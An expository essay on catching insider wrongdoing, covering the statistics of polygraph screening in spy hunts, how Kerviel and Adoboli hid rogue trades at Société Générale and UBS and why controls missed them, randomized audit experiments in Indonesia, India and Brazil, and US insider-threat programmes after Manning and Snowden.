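When very few of the people tested are spies, catching a larger share of the spies hardly raises the chance that someone who fails the test is a spy. If the strict test caught all ten spies and still failed 1,598 loyal people, that chance would rise only to about 1 in 160. To raise it much further, an agency has to fail a smaller share of loyal people or test a group in which spies are more common.

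It can raise b by narrowing the list of suspects before it tests anyone. Suppose that exactly one of the 40 CIA employees on the 1993 list was a spy. About seven of them would fail the strict test, and each of the seven would have roughly a 1 in 9 chance of being the spy. Now add a financial check that flags 80% of paid spies and 5% of loyal staff (these figures are invented). Someone who failed both would have about a 2 in 3 chance of being the spy, although the spy would have a 36% chance of passing at least one. This assumes that the errors of the two checks are unrelated, and a loyal officer with large debts might well fail both. The example still explains why it mattered so much to combine the signals about Ames, and why the FBI suffered so much from not knowing which of its own people had known about the lost sources.

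The National Research Council's example assumes that the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That is higher than the median of 0.86 the Council found in laboratory data, and real screening is probably less accurate than the laboratory tests. In nearly all the research, examiners asked people about a specific incident, such as a mock crime, whereas in screening they ask broad questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person. A determined spy may also have learned to control his reactions.

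The National Research Council says that an agency with many false positives must either hold back the careers of loyal people or spend a lot of investigators' time clearing them. The CIA did some of both after the Ames case. The Webster commission reports that tighter testing left the agency with several hundred unresolved cases, some open for years, and that colleagues called the officers involved "ghosts". The authorities eventually closed all but a few of the cases as unrelated to spying.

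The FBI had a very different experience when it tested about 500 senior managers after Hanssen's arrest, with only four results left unresolved. By the Council's figures, a strict threshold would have failed about 80 loyal people in a group that size, and a lenient one about two. This rough comparison suggests that the FBI's threshold was near the lenient end, where most spies would pass.

Supporters reply that screening has value beyond what the charts show, because expecting a test may discourage people from spying or applying for the job, and some people will admit to an examiner things that no record would reveal. The National Research Council accepts that screening probably has some such value. The Webster commission considered deterrence and admissions the polygraph's most significant contribution. It recommended testing staff with the most sensitive access, but never punishing anyone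 solely because of the result.

Hanssen's case gives the deterrence argument some support. He told his debriefers that if he had thought the risk of detection very great, he "would never have done it". He also broke off contact in December 1991, when he knew that a new hunt for spies was starting. He said he stopped out of guilt, but the inspector general doubted this. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the hunt.

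This kind of deterrence depends on what employees believe about the test, so it could weaken if they learned how many spies pass. The Council also warned that agencies which trust the polygraph too much may relax their other checks. It concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening staff at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The department kept its programme but cut the number of employees covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

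## Rogue trading at Société Générale and UBS: 2005 to 2012

Eleven kinds of check at Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, turned up something odd about a trader named Jérôme Kerviel. Staff read the results, whereas nobody had read the FBI's computer logs. They also asked about them, but usually they asked Kerviel himself. On Saturday 19 January 2008, somebody finally asked an outside bank instead. By then Kerviel had a €49 billion bet on rising share prices, and the affair cost Société Générale €4.9 billion.

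### How a one-way bet looked balanced

Kerviel's desk sold turbo warrants, which let customers bet on a share or an index with a small stake. The bank offset each sale with a purchase, so it should have gained or lost little whichever way prices moved. From July 2007 he also looked for mispriced warrants from rival banks, and had to hedge those trades the same way. His job did not include betting large sums on the direction of the market.

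He did so anyway, mostly with futures on share indexes such as Germany's DAX, and hid each real bet behind an invented trade in the opposite direction. Suppose, with made-up figures, that he has really sold €1,000 million of futures and enters a false purchase of the same amount. The bank's system adds the two:

−€1,000 million + €1,000 million = 0

If the market rises by 1%, he loses €10 million, but the system shows a €10 million gain on the false purchase, so his recorded result does not change. The desk had a risk limit of €125 million on its net position. His manager checked the net position properly, but positions of around €30 billion passed because the recorded net position looked small.

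Société Générale's internal inspection report, *Mission Green* (2008), describes three kinds of false entry. The inspectors counted 947 invented trades that offset real positions. Another 115 came in pairs, a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different prices, which created a false gain or loss without changing the position. One pair in March 2007 recorded a loss of €22.7 million on the shares of a solar company. The inspectors also found at least nine accounting adjustments that temporarily cancelled the trader's earnings. They believed they had found nearly all the false trades, though a few of the 947 could be genuine typing errors.

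Many of these entries hid profits. Kerviel's concealed bets had made about €1.5 billion by the end of 2007, more than a trader in his job could have explained, and he declared only €43 million. He removed the false trades before anyone would ask the supposed other party to confirm or pay for them, and replaced them with new ones. When colleagues questioned him, he lied, and seven times he used forged emails.

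He made his first false trades in July 2005 to hide a position of about €10 million in one company's shares. His hidden positions reached about €140 million in August 2006 and €28 billion by the end of June 2007.

### Why 74 alerts did not stop him

Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts, of which 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link. They defined an alert as any email exchange about Kerviel's trades that involved a control department and revealed an anomaly. An alert was indirectly linked if the anomaly arose from many trades, only a few of them fraudulent. The count excludes warnings that reached his managers in other ways, including his surprising profits and letters from a futures exchange.

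| What staff were checking | Alerts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his manager, and made sure the figure fell again |
| Traders' figures against the accounts | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; managers they told did not react |
| Trading system against settlement system | 10 | Did not verify his account or tell their superiors |
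| Large changes in account balances | 7 | Confirmed only that internal management data explained the balance |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | Did not verify his account or tell their superiors |
| Trades between companies in the group | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Five other checks | 8 | Closed seven; the eighth exposed him |

In June 2007 the comparison between group companies revealed two differences in earnings, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Other anomalies were small but strange, such as a trade due to mature on a Saturday.

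The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had broken their procedures. The procedures generally required staff to clear a discrepancy. When they asked Kerviel about one, he cancelled or changed the trade that had caused it, so the two sets of records matched and staff closed the alert without an honest explanation. A trade that is cancelled as soon as somebody asks about it is more suspicious than one that stays in the books, but nobody was responsible for counting how often this happened.

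Kerviel prompted one of the alerts himself in December 2007, when he asked the operations department, which processed trades, why he owed €1.2 million in brokers' commissions. The amount surprised the staff too, but they checked only that the charges matched the brokers' invoices, as their task required, and told no one senior. The charges were high at least partly because the brokers had carried out his very large real trades.

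He also varied his false entries so that different people dealt with them. Someone who saw one odd trade in six months could reasonably blame a typing error, particularly in an understaffed department whose trading volumes had doubled in a year.

Even so, a small amount of independent checking would probably have caught him. There were 38 directly linked alerts before the one that exposed him. If staff had verified each with an outside party with probability p, chosen at random, the chance that they would have verified at least one is

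1 − (1 − p)^38

For p = 5% this is 86%, and for p = 10% it is 98%. Not every alert involved an outside party whom staff could ask, and one forged email might have satisfied a careless checker, so the real chances would have been lower. But if bank staff had verified even occasionally, 38 failures in a row would have been very unlikely.

### The missing checks and the trail of cash

No department monitored cancelled or modified trades, and none checked for positions with a high nominal value, meaning the full face value of the contracts before gains and losses offset each other. In the invented example above, the net position is zero but the nominal value is €2,000 million. The inspectors thought either check would probably have exposed the fraud.

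Cash was harder for Kerviel to disguise, because his real futures required deposits and his invented trades did not. From April 2007 his main trading account required on average a quarter of the net deposits his division made through the bank's Frankfurt broker, and 60% early that November. Warrants for retail customers could not explain this. As at Barings, whoever paid the deposits could have compared them with the business that supposedly required them.

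The broker sent the bank a daily statement with a separate figure for each account. The office that received it was responsible only for covering the total, and did not know that one of the accounts was Kerviel's alone. A manager five levels above him received a monthly breakdown of deposit costs but was too senior to study it in detail. Kerviel's two immediate superiors did not receive it.

The inspectors said only that close analysis of this cash data "might have allowed the fraud to be detected". Payments for Kerviel's bets were hard to spot within much larger daily totals, and the cash balance for each trading account mixed loans, share purchases and trading results. But some amounts stood out without any analysis. In July 2007 the manager two levels above Kerviel learned that Kerviel's account had borrowed €500 million twice. He asked whether Kerviel still needed the loans, and Kerviel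 replied that he no longer did because a client had repaid a product.

Supervisors also missed other warning signs. The desk had no manager from mid-January to the start of April 2007, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main trading account. By the end of that month he had built a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. The new manager had no trading experience and did not look at individual trades. Kerviel's declared earnings in 2007 were six times those of 2006. Of these, €25 million supposedly came from trading rivals' warrants, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million to that business. A senior manager raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times but accepted his reasons, so he did not take a two-week break in which someone else would have done his work.

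In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale twice about Kerviel's trading. One of its questions was about purchases of 6,000 DAX contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department got an explanation from Kerviel and sent it to his manager as a check, but the manager did not react. The explanation contradicted Eurex about whether Kerviel had been buying or selling. According to Société Générale, Eurex was wrong on that point, which may have made its letters easier to dismiss.

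### How the bank found him

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his profits behind eight false contracts with another company in the group. On 2 January 2008 he began changing the other party to the contracts to an outside broker. On 7 January the risk department's figures showed a huge exposure to that broker, and staff suspected an error. The person who asked Kerviel about it later admitted that she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the contracts on 9 January, and the risk department closed the matter the next day.

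The day before he cancelled the trades, however, the operations department had sent a copy of them to the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold. The accountants needed the position at 31 December, so the trades still counted in their calculation despite being cancelled in January. On 15 January they found that the eight contracts added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the total that determines its capital requirement.

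For two days they treated this largely as a technical question about how to classify the trades. They repeatedly asked Kerviel about it but did not understand his answers. When he learned that the figure was so high because the bank had no collateral agreement with the broker, he said the true counterparty was a different, larger bank, which would have reduced the figure to about €390 million.

On Friday 18 January the accountants warned the trading division. A member of staff there was surprised by the size of the contracts and by the idea that the counterparty was a broker. Kerviel sent him a forged email that appeared to come from the second bank. That evening a colleague of the staff member took over the case and suggested phoning a contact at that bank the next day. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), the colleague knew this contact personally.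 The call showed that the trade did not exist.

By Sunday the bank had found the €49 billion position. It sold the position from Monday to Wednesday and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the previous year's hidden profit. About 30 months had passed since the first false trade, slightly less than Leeson's 32.

The phone call was a confirmation, and it worked because the caller chose whom to ask. The bank was also lucky, because the accountants might have had no reason to pursue Kerviel if he had named a counterparty that required less capital from the start. They persisted because their figure was still wrong after he corrected the trades, whereas in most earlier cases his correction had removed the anomaly.

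Afterwards the inspectors searched the bank's other trading desks for the same techniques and warning signs. They examined 315 people and concluded that none had used Kerviel's methods.

### Who else knew

In February 2008 the inspectors reported no sign that anyone inside or outside the bank had knowingly helped Kerviel. By May they had found indications that his trading assistant had done so. The assistant had entered almost 15% of the false trades and seven adjustments of more than €50 million each. On 31 December 2007 he had sent Kerviel an email with the figure €1,464,129,513 in the subject line, very close to the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated. The inspectors could not question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and left the courts to decide whether he was an accomplice.

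The assistant worked in the operations department and was responsible for the first check on Kerviel's trading. Other departments usually took their questions to him. In July 2007 one of them asked him about a discrepancy, and he passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged. Whether or not he knew it was false, the colleague who received it had reason to believe that someone independent of Kerviel was vouching for it.

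Kerviel has said that his superiors knew what he was doing. The inspectors concluded in May that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew about his methods or the size of his positions. They also found that his former manager had allowed him to bet on market movements within the day, outside his assignment, and had exchanged emails with him about it from November 2004. In July 2005 the same manager reprimanded him for keeping a position of around €10 million overnight. His managers had therefore tolerated smaller bets, which could have led him to think that they would accept larger ones, but this does not show that they knew about positions of €30 billion.

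The inspectors worked for the bank, so their conclusion is partly a self-report, although they criticised its managers severely. They also could not interview the former manager, who had left. French courts later cut the damages Kerviel owed the bank, but that doesn't settle what his superiors knew, because a bank can contribute to its own loss through poor supervision without knowing about the fraud.

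### UBS after its own review

Other banks studied the case within months. In March 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, published advice on rogue trading that covered trading limits and whether control staff challenged traders. UBS, a large Swiss bank, reviewed its own defences in July and found no weakness that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over a long period. In December 2008, unauthorised trading and concealment began on its London desk for exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose shares trade like a company's.

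UBS discovered the trading on 14 September 2011, after about 33 months, and lost $2.3 billion. The trader, Kweku Adoboli, had hidden real bets on index futures behind invented offsetting trades, much as Kerviel had. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), which fined UBS £29.7 million, shows that the bank had identified several of the relevant weaknesses in 2008 and considered them resolved by December 2010:

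| UBS's review, July 2008 | UBS's follow-up, December 2010 | What happened in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of cancelled and amended trades were not revealing abnormal patterns | A new computer system had made supervisors better able to see them | Reports on the desk's fund trades went to its former supervisor; reports on its futures did not work until 26 August, and then went only to the traders |
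| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had dealt with this | Operations staff cleared discrepancies on the traders' explanations |
| The controls on exchange-traded funds might need a separate review | This was unnecessary because internal audit had recently covered the desk | The loss arose on that desk |

The first row is the most striking because Société Générale had failed to monitor cancelled trades. UBS had a control for this, but its reports went to the wrong people. Part of this fault arose when the desk moved to a new division in April 2011, after the follow-up. UBS would probably have discovered the fault within a day if someone had then entered a dummy cancellation and checked who received the report. Its internal auditors had warned in June 2010 that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed. They rated the problem as medium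 risk, which allowed them to close it on documentary evidence without testing the remedy, and they were satisfied that UBS had resolved it.

The failure in the second row was also the main failure at Société Générale. UBS's operations staff saw their role as helping traders to clear discrepancies efficiently, and some hoped to become traders. The desk produced so many discrepancies that junior staff had come to expect them. One of Adoboli's invented trades appeared on the daily list of exceptions from mid-July 2011 until he reversed it in August, and a junior employee accepted his explanation. In August he also asked the finance department to temporarily leave a total of $1.6 billion of gains and losses out of the desk's results, and the junior controller responsible did not challenge him adequately.

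On 19 August, staff did report one discrepancy to senior managers, an unexplained 209 million Swiss francs found in the July balance-sheet check. A risk committee discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk. On 31 August Adoboli cleared the discrepancy himself, and the next day the operations department confirmed that the positions were flat. UBS discovered the fraud two weeks later.

Managers again seemed to treat success as a reason to leave a trader alone. The desk earned $9 million in all of 2010, $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and $52 million in the second. Its managers expected some growth because they had raised its risk limits, but earnings grew several times faster than the limits and nobody asked why. Between 23 June and 15 July the desk exceeded its limits four times. On one of these occasions the supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit, while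 reminding them that they needed permission to exceed the limits.

At his trial, Adoboli blamed the bank's culture, according to Huffington Post's *UBS Fined £29.7m Over Rogue Trader Kweku Adoboli* (2012). The court convicted him of two counts of fraud, acquitted him of four counts of false accounting, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. The FSA agreed that the bank had not disciplined the desk for breaking its limits, but treated UBS as a victim of fraud when setting the fine. The regulator had itself seen the findings of the 2008 review and had mistakenly been satisfied with UBS's plans to correct the weaknesses.

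### New European guidelines

On 12 October 2010, before UBS discovered its loss, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which brought together national regulators, published 17 principles for trading departments in its *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities*. Five cover governance, ten cover internal controls and two cover internal reporting. According to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010), the main demands were that banks set and enforce a limit on how much each trader could buy and sell, record traders' voices when they made deals, and have systems that warned of breaches. After objections from the industry, the committee did not require systems that could produce an audit at the push of a button.

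The guidelines applied to every bank, in proportion to its business. Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada, said in *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities* that they left national regulators "wiggle room" to go further. Banks had until the end of June 2011 to implement them. By then Adoboli had been hiding trades for two and a half years, and he made most of his losses after that date.

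## Field experiments on audits: 2003 to 2018

The European guidelines of 2010 applied to every bank, so there were no similar banks without them for comparison. Inquiries after a scandal can identify a check that would have caught Kerviel, but they can't count the traders whom an existing check deterred, and surveys of solved frauds miss those people too. Since 2003, several groups of economists have measured this deterrent effect directly in Indonesia, India and Brazil, where governments chose at random who would face an audit or what kind of audit it would be.

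### When a theft stops paying

The theory behind these experiments treats the operator as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces it back at least as far as a 1974 paper by the economists Becker and Stigler. Let g be the gain from an unauthorised action, p the chance that somebody detects and punishes it, and F everything the operator would then lose. A rational operator refrains when

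p × F > g

A clerk wants to steal £900 using a false invoice, and being caught would cost her £12,000 in repayment, lost wages and legal trouble. She refrains if p, her chance of being caught, is above 900/12,000, or 7.5%. The owner has time to check one month's invoices a year, and he always finds any false invoice in the month he checks. If he picks the month at random, p is one in twelve and her expected loss is £1,000, which is more than she would steal. If he always checks June, he does the same amount of work, but she can steal in July at no risk.

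Now suppose the owner sends an accountant who would keep quiet for £3,000. Being caught then costs the clerk £3,000, so her expected loss falls to £250, and the owner would have to check about four months in twelve to deter her. Olken points out that when monitors are corruptible, more monitoring may only move money from one official to another. If the clerk could choose the accountant, she could pick one who never looks closely and wouldn't need to pay a bribe.

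### Village roads in Java

Olken tested audits in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road, usually with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800. An elected local team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The reported total had to match the grant, so any stolen money was hidden among the entries.

Olken compared each village's reported spending, item by item, with an independent estimate of what its road had cost. When the road was finished, engineers dug ten small square holes at random points and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers and buyers outside the village what the materials cost, and asked workers what the project had paid them. Some material is always lost, such as sand that blows off lorries, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. After allowing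 for this, he found that about 24% of a village's spending was unaccounted for on average. Nearly all of the gap came from overstated quantities. The reported prices were accurate, probably because a price is much easier to check than the depth of a layer of rock.

A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Missing spending on the road was 19.2% in these villages and 27.7% in the others. If the audits had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The evidence was stronger when Olken included the culverts and retaining walls alongside the roads. It was weaker in one calculation, which put the effect on the roads alone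 at just under five percentage points. He concluded that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and the rest only after the engineers had finished measuring. The effect was about the same in both groups, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit. Everyone knew the audit was coming, but advance warning mainly helps people who can tidy their files or delay misconduct until scrutiny eases. A village team whose road was too thin could pass only by buying the missing rock.

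Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when villages were certain to be audited, because punishment could remain unlikely. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or bids taken orally, and few if any would have supported a prosecution. If the clerk's accountant checked every invoice but could prove only one theft in twenty, the clerk's expected loss would be £600 and she would still profit from stealing. The size of the penalty also mattered. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken's estimate of missing spending in those villages was only about 6%.

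The auditors did not examine who got paid work on the road. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have this work than in other villages. That is a large difference, since only about 30% of all households Olken surveyed had a paid worker on the road. He suspects that officials had switched to favouritism that nobody was checking, though he says they may have hired people they trusted to do the job well.

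He also tested supervision by the villagers, who already held meetings at which the project team accounted for the money. In some villages his staff sent hundreds of invitations, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others they added an anonymous comment form and read out a summary of the replies. Neither measure clearly reduced total missing spending. The invitations cut missing wages substantially, apparently because workers came to defend their own pay. But few people had a personal reason to challenge missing materials such as gravel, and materials made up most of the budget.

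The comment forms seemed to reduce missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points when schools distributed them. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out, and the comments from those villages were more favourable to the project. The heads had probably given the forms to people they expected to support it, which let the local government influence who would judge its work.

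### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Under the rules, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, much as Coster had hired McKesson's. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Even so, auditors typically charged about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some were presumably not taking them all.

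Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change these terms for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in this group and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

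Near the end of the second year, the engineers rechecked plants that were still hiring their own auditors. The auditors did not know this would happen. They had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the engineers found 19% in that range. An invented reading just under the limit passes and probably attracts less attention than a very low one. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors had not taken measurements.

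Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new arrangement reduced such readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it, so better auditors do not explain the change.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the deterrence condition, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account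 for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The experiment changed everything at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed, but two results offer hints. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors who had recently experienced a recheck also became more accurate at plants where they had not expected one. The researchers argue that each part depends on the others, because a plant could pay an auditor privately on top of a generous official fee if nobody repeated the readings, and rechecks would be a weak incentive for an auditor who still depended on the plant for next year's work. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

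### When more inspections add little

The Gujarat regulator also sent out its own inspectors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether it should send them more often. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

In the 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, which were the ones it punished heavily. It already had a fair idea of which plants they were. When it chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year.

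Random visits add so little here because they miss most of the extreme polluters. Suppose 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and the inspectors have a list of 20 suspects that includes 4 of the 5. Visiting the 20 suspects finds four extreme polluters, while 20 random visits find one on average. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model of the regulator's behaviour that the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

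Some visits should remain random, because inspectors who only follow their list will never find the fifth polluter in the example. The same study concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A bad list can be worse than none, as when the FBI's spy hunters concentrated on their best suspects, all of them at the CIA, while Hanssen worked at the FBI itself. An inspector's judgement therefore deserves more weight where later measurements regularly show whether it was right, as they can with emissions from a chimney.

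### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has used random selection on a much larger scale. In 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery, and auditing how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine accounts, inspect building work and check that public services exist. A second random draw decides which projects they examine, and they need approval from headquarters to look at others. The government recruits auditors by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams, which makes them harder to bribe.

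*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities on their first audit with others that had been audited before, which was possible because the lottery drew some places more than once. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with a previous audit. Mayors did not know how many lotteries the government would hold in future, and they seem to have judged the risk of an audit from experience. A fully informed mayor would have had no reason to treat a past audit as a warning, since both groups had the same chance of being drawn. Mayors also learned from audits of neighbouring municipalities, and each additional one reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with local media.

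The 8% figure measures the effect of having already been audited, in a country where everyone could expect an audit. The lottery's total deterrent effect on corruption could be considerably larger. Brazil's audit office came closer to testing that total effect in 2009, when it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. According to Avis and colleagues, this raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about a fifth.

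Audited municipalities were also 20% more likely to face legal action later. The economists' model attributes 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters removing dishonest mayors or to concerns about re-election. This breakdown depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8% estimate, which comes directly from the lottery.

This study measures corruption by what the auditors found, so mayors who had only learned to hide it better would appear to have become more honest. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it. Olken's study is less vulnerable to this error because engineers measured the roads separately and the villagers did not know they were coming.

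The audits may have had less effect on officials below the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that in the short run the audits improved only management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising because the same audits removed corrupt politicians from office.

### Which features have causal support

The best-supported measure is raising the chance of an audit. Governments did this in randomly chosen places in Indonesia and then in Brazil in 2009, and wrongdoing fell by a worthwhile amount each time. The measure also appears affordable, since an Indonesian audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468 per village. Olken suspects that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he did not test this.

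Strong evidence supports independent selection, fixed pay and rechecks when they are used together. A company that rotates its auditors but still negotiates their fees can't assume it will get the same result as in Gujarat.

There is less direct evidence for surprise audits than their prominence in audit manuals might suggest. None of these experiments compared an announced audit with an equally thorough unannounced one. Avis and colleagues contrast Brazil's lottery with Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. They note that Brazilian politicians could not anticipate their audits, but the two places differ in many other ways.

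The experiments were also short. The Gujarat trial lasted two years, and Olken studied a single round of road building. He warns that villages and auditors who met repeatedly might find it easier to arrange bribes, and suggests rotating auditors frequently as one answer.

In all three countries, someone could go back and measure the harm in a road, a chimney or a half-built school. A spy who copies a file leaves nothing similar to measure, so even an independent, well-paid auditor might have nothing to recheck unless a computer had logged the spy's search.

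The people under audit also had something to lose, such as an elected office or a factory's electricity supply. But a trader hiding a large loss would already lose his job and perhaps his freedom if caught, so another unauthorised trade adds little to the penalty F, and a lucky one might recover the loss. Telling him that an audit is likely next month could even encourage him to bet more beforehand.

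## Insider threat programmes after Manning and Snowden: 2010 to 2025

Copying secrets causes no physical damage to measure, so an organisation trying to catch it has to rely mainly on computer logs and on what colleagues notice. After Chelsea Manning's leak in 2010, the US government told its agencies to use both systematically.

### Manning and the order of 2011

Manning, then known as Bradley, was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The Army learned of this from an outsider. According to Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks*, Manning confessed in online chats to Adrian Lamo, a convicted hacker, who passed the chat logs to the authorities. They arrested Manning in May 2010.

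Investigators then found traces or full copies of more than 10,000 downloaded documents on Manning's computer, according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*, which also reports that Manning had searched for information about WikiLeaks and its founder more than 100 times. However, a witness told the court-martial that no rule stopped analysts from spending idle hours browsing SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, according to PBS's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills*.

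The Pentagon dealt with the copying first. Its reviews found that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media such as discs and that it had limited means of monitoring users, according to the military news service DVIDS. By March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet terminals. On the few terminals that could still write, new software would report every write as it happened, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks*.

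Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed on 7 October 2011, required every agency that used classified networks to run an insider threat programme. Minimum standards followed in November 2012. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces both texts. The standards require each agency to have a central team that combines information from security, counter-intelligence, computer, personnel and law enforcement staff. The team can draw on travel records, financial disclosures, disciplinary files and print logs, so it could combine the kinds of signal that remained separate in the Ames case.

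Agencies must also be able to monitor what users do on all classified networks. They must train everyone with a security clearance within 30 days of starting and every year thereafter. The training covers the signs of a threat and the duty to report colleagues who show them. The central team must record each reported matter and how it responded. A security officer could still dismiss a tip like the one about Aragoncillo, but he would have to leave a record that someone else could question.

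Many agencies had still not fully met the 2012 standards in 2018, when the government's insider threat task force produced a more advanced framework. In January of that year, the Department of Defense Inspector General was still telling the Army to complete and carry out a plan for monitoring users, according to the inspector general's *Followup to DODIG-2018-068* (2019).

The next major leak came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The 2011 order had made the NSA's director and the defence secretary jointly responsible for technical safeguards and for independently checking other agencies' compliance.

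### Snowden and the two-person rule

The Department of Defense Inspector General estimated in 2016 that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had taken about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Rappler reported that the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, said there had been no red flags. Newspapers began publishing the material in June 2013, and Snowden identified himself a few days later.

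Snowden had worked as a system administrator. The Washington Times (2013) reported Alexander's estimate that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access. Administrators set permissions, repair accounts and move data between machines, so copying thousands of files can look like routine maintenance. On many systems they can also alter the logs, so a log is an independent record only if the organisation keeps a copy on a machine that the administrators do not control.

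Alexander's main answer was a two-person rule. Administrators could access or move key information only with a second administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked to anyone who came alone. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, points out that the US Navy had introduced the same rule for encryption keys after John Walker, one of its officers, sold keys to the Soviet Union. Unlike segregation of duties, which gives two people different parts of a task, the two-person rule has both watch the same part at the same time. A lone insider has to recruit or deceive the second person. Deception may be easy if that person does not understand the commands on the screen, or has come to trust a colleague after months of dull joint visits to the server room. The rule also roughly doubles the staff time for every task it covers, and Alexander said there were about 15,000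 sites to convert.

The NSA started 40 security measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The inspector general's auditors chose seven measures to review, all dealing with administrators and other high-risk users, and visited four sites in the first half of 2016.

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new model with tiers of administrator access | Implemented |
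| A count of administrators, and removal of access that people did not need | Implemented |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented; server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly implemented; some high-risk users still lacked it |
| Technology to oversee privileged users | Not fully implemented |
| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved; the number rose |
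| Fewer people allowed to transfer data on removable media | Not achieved; the number rose |

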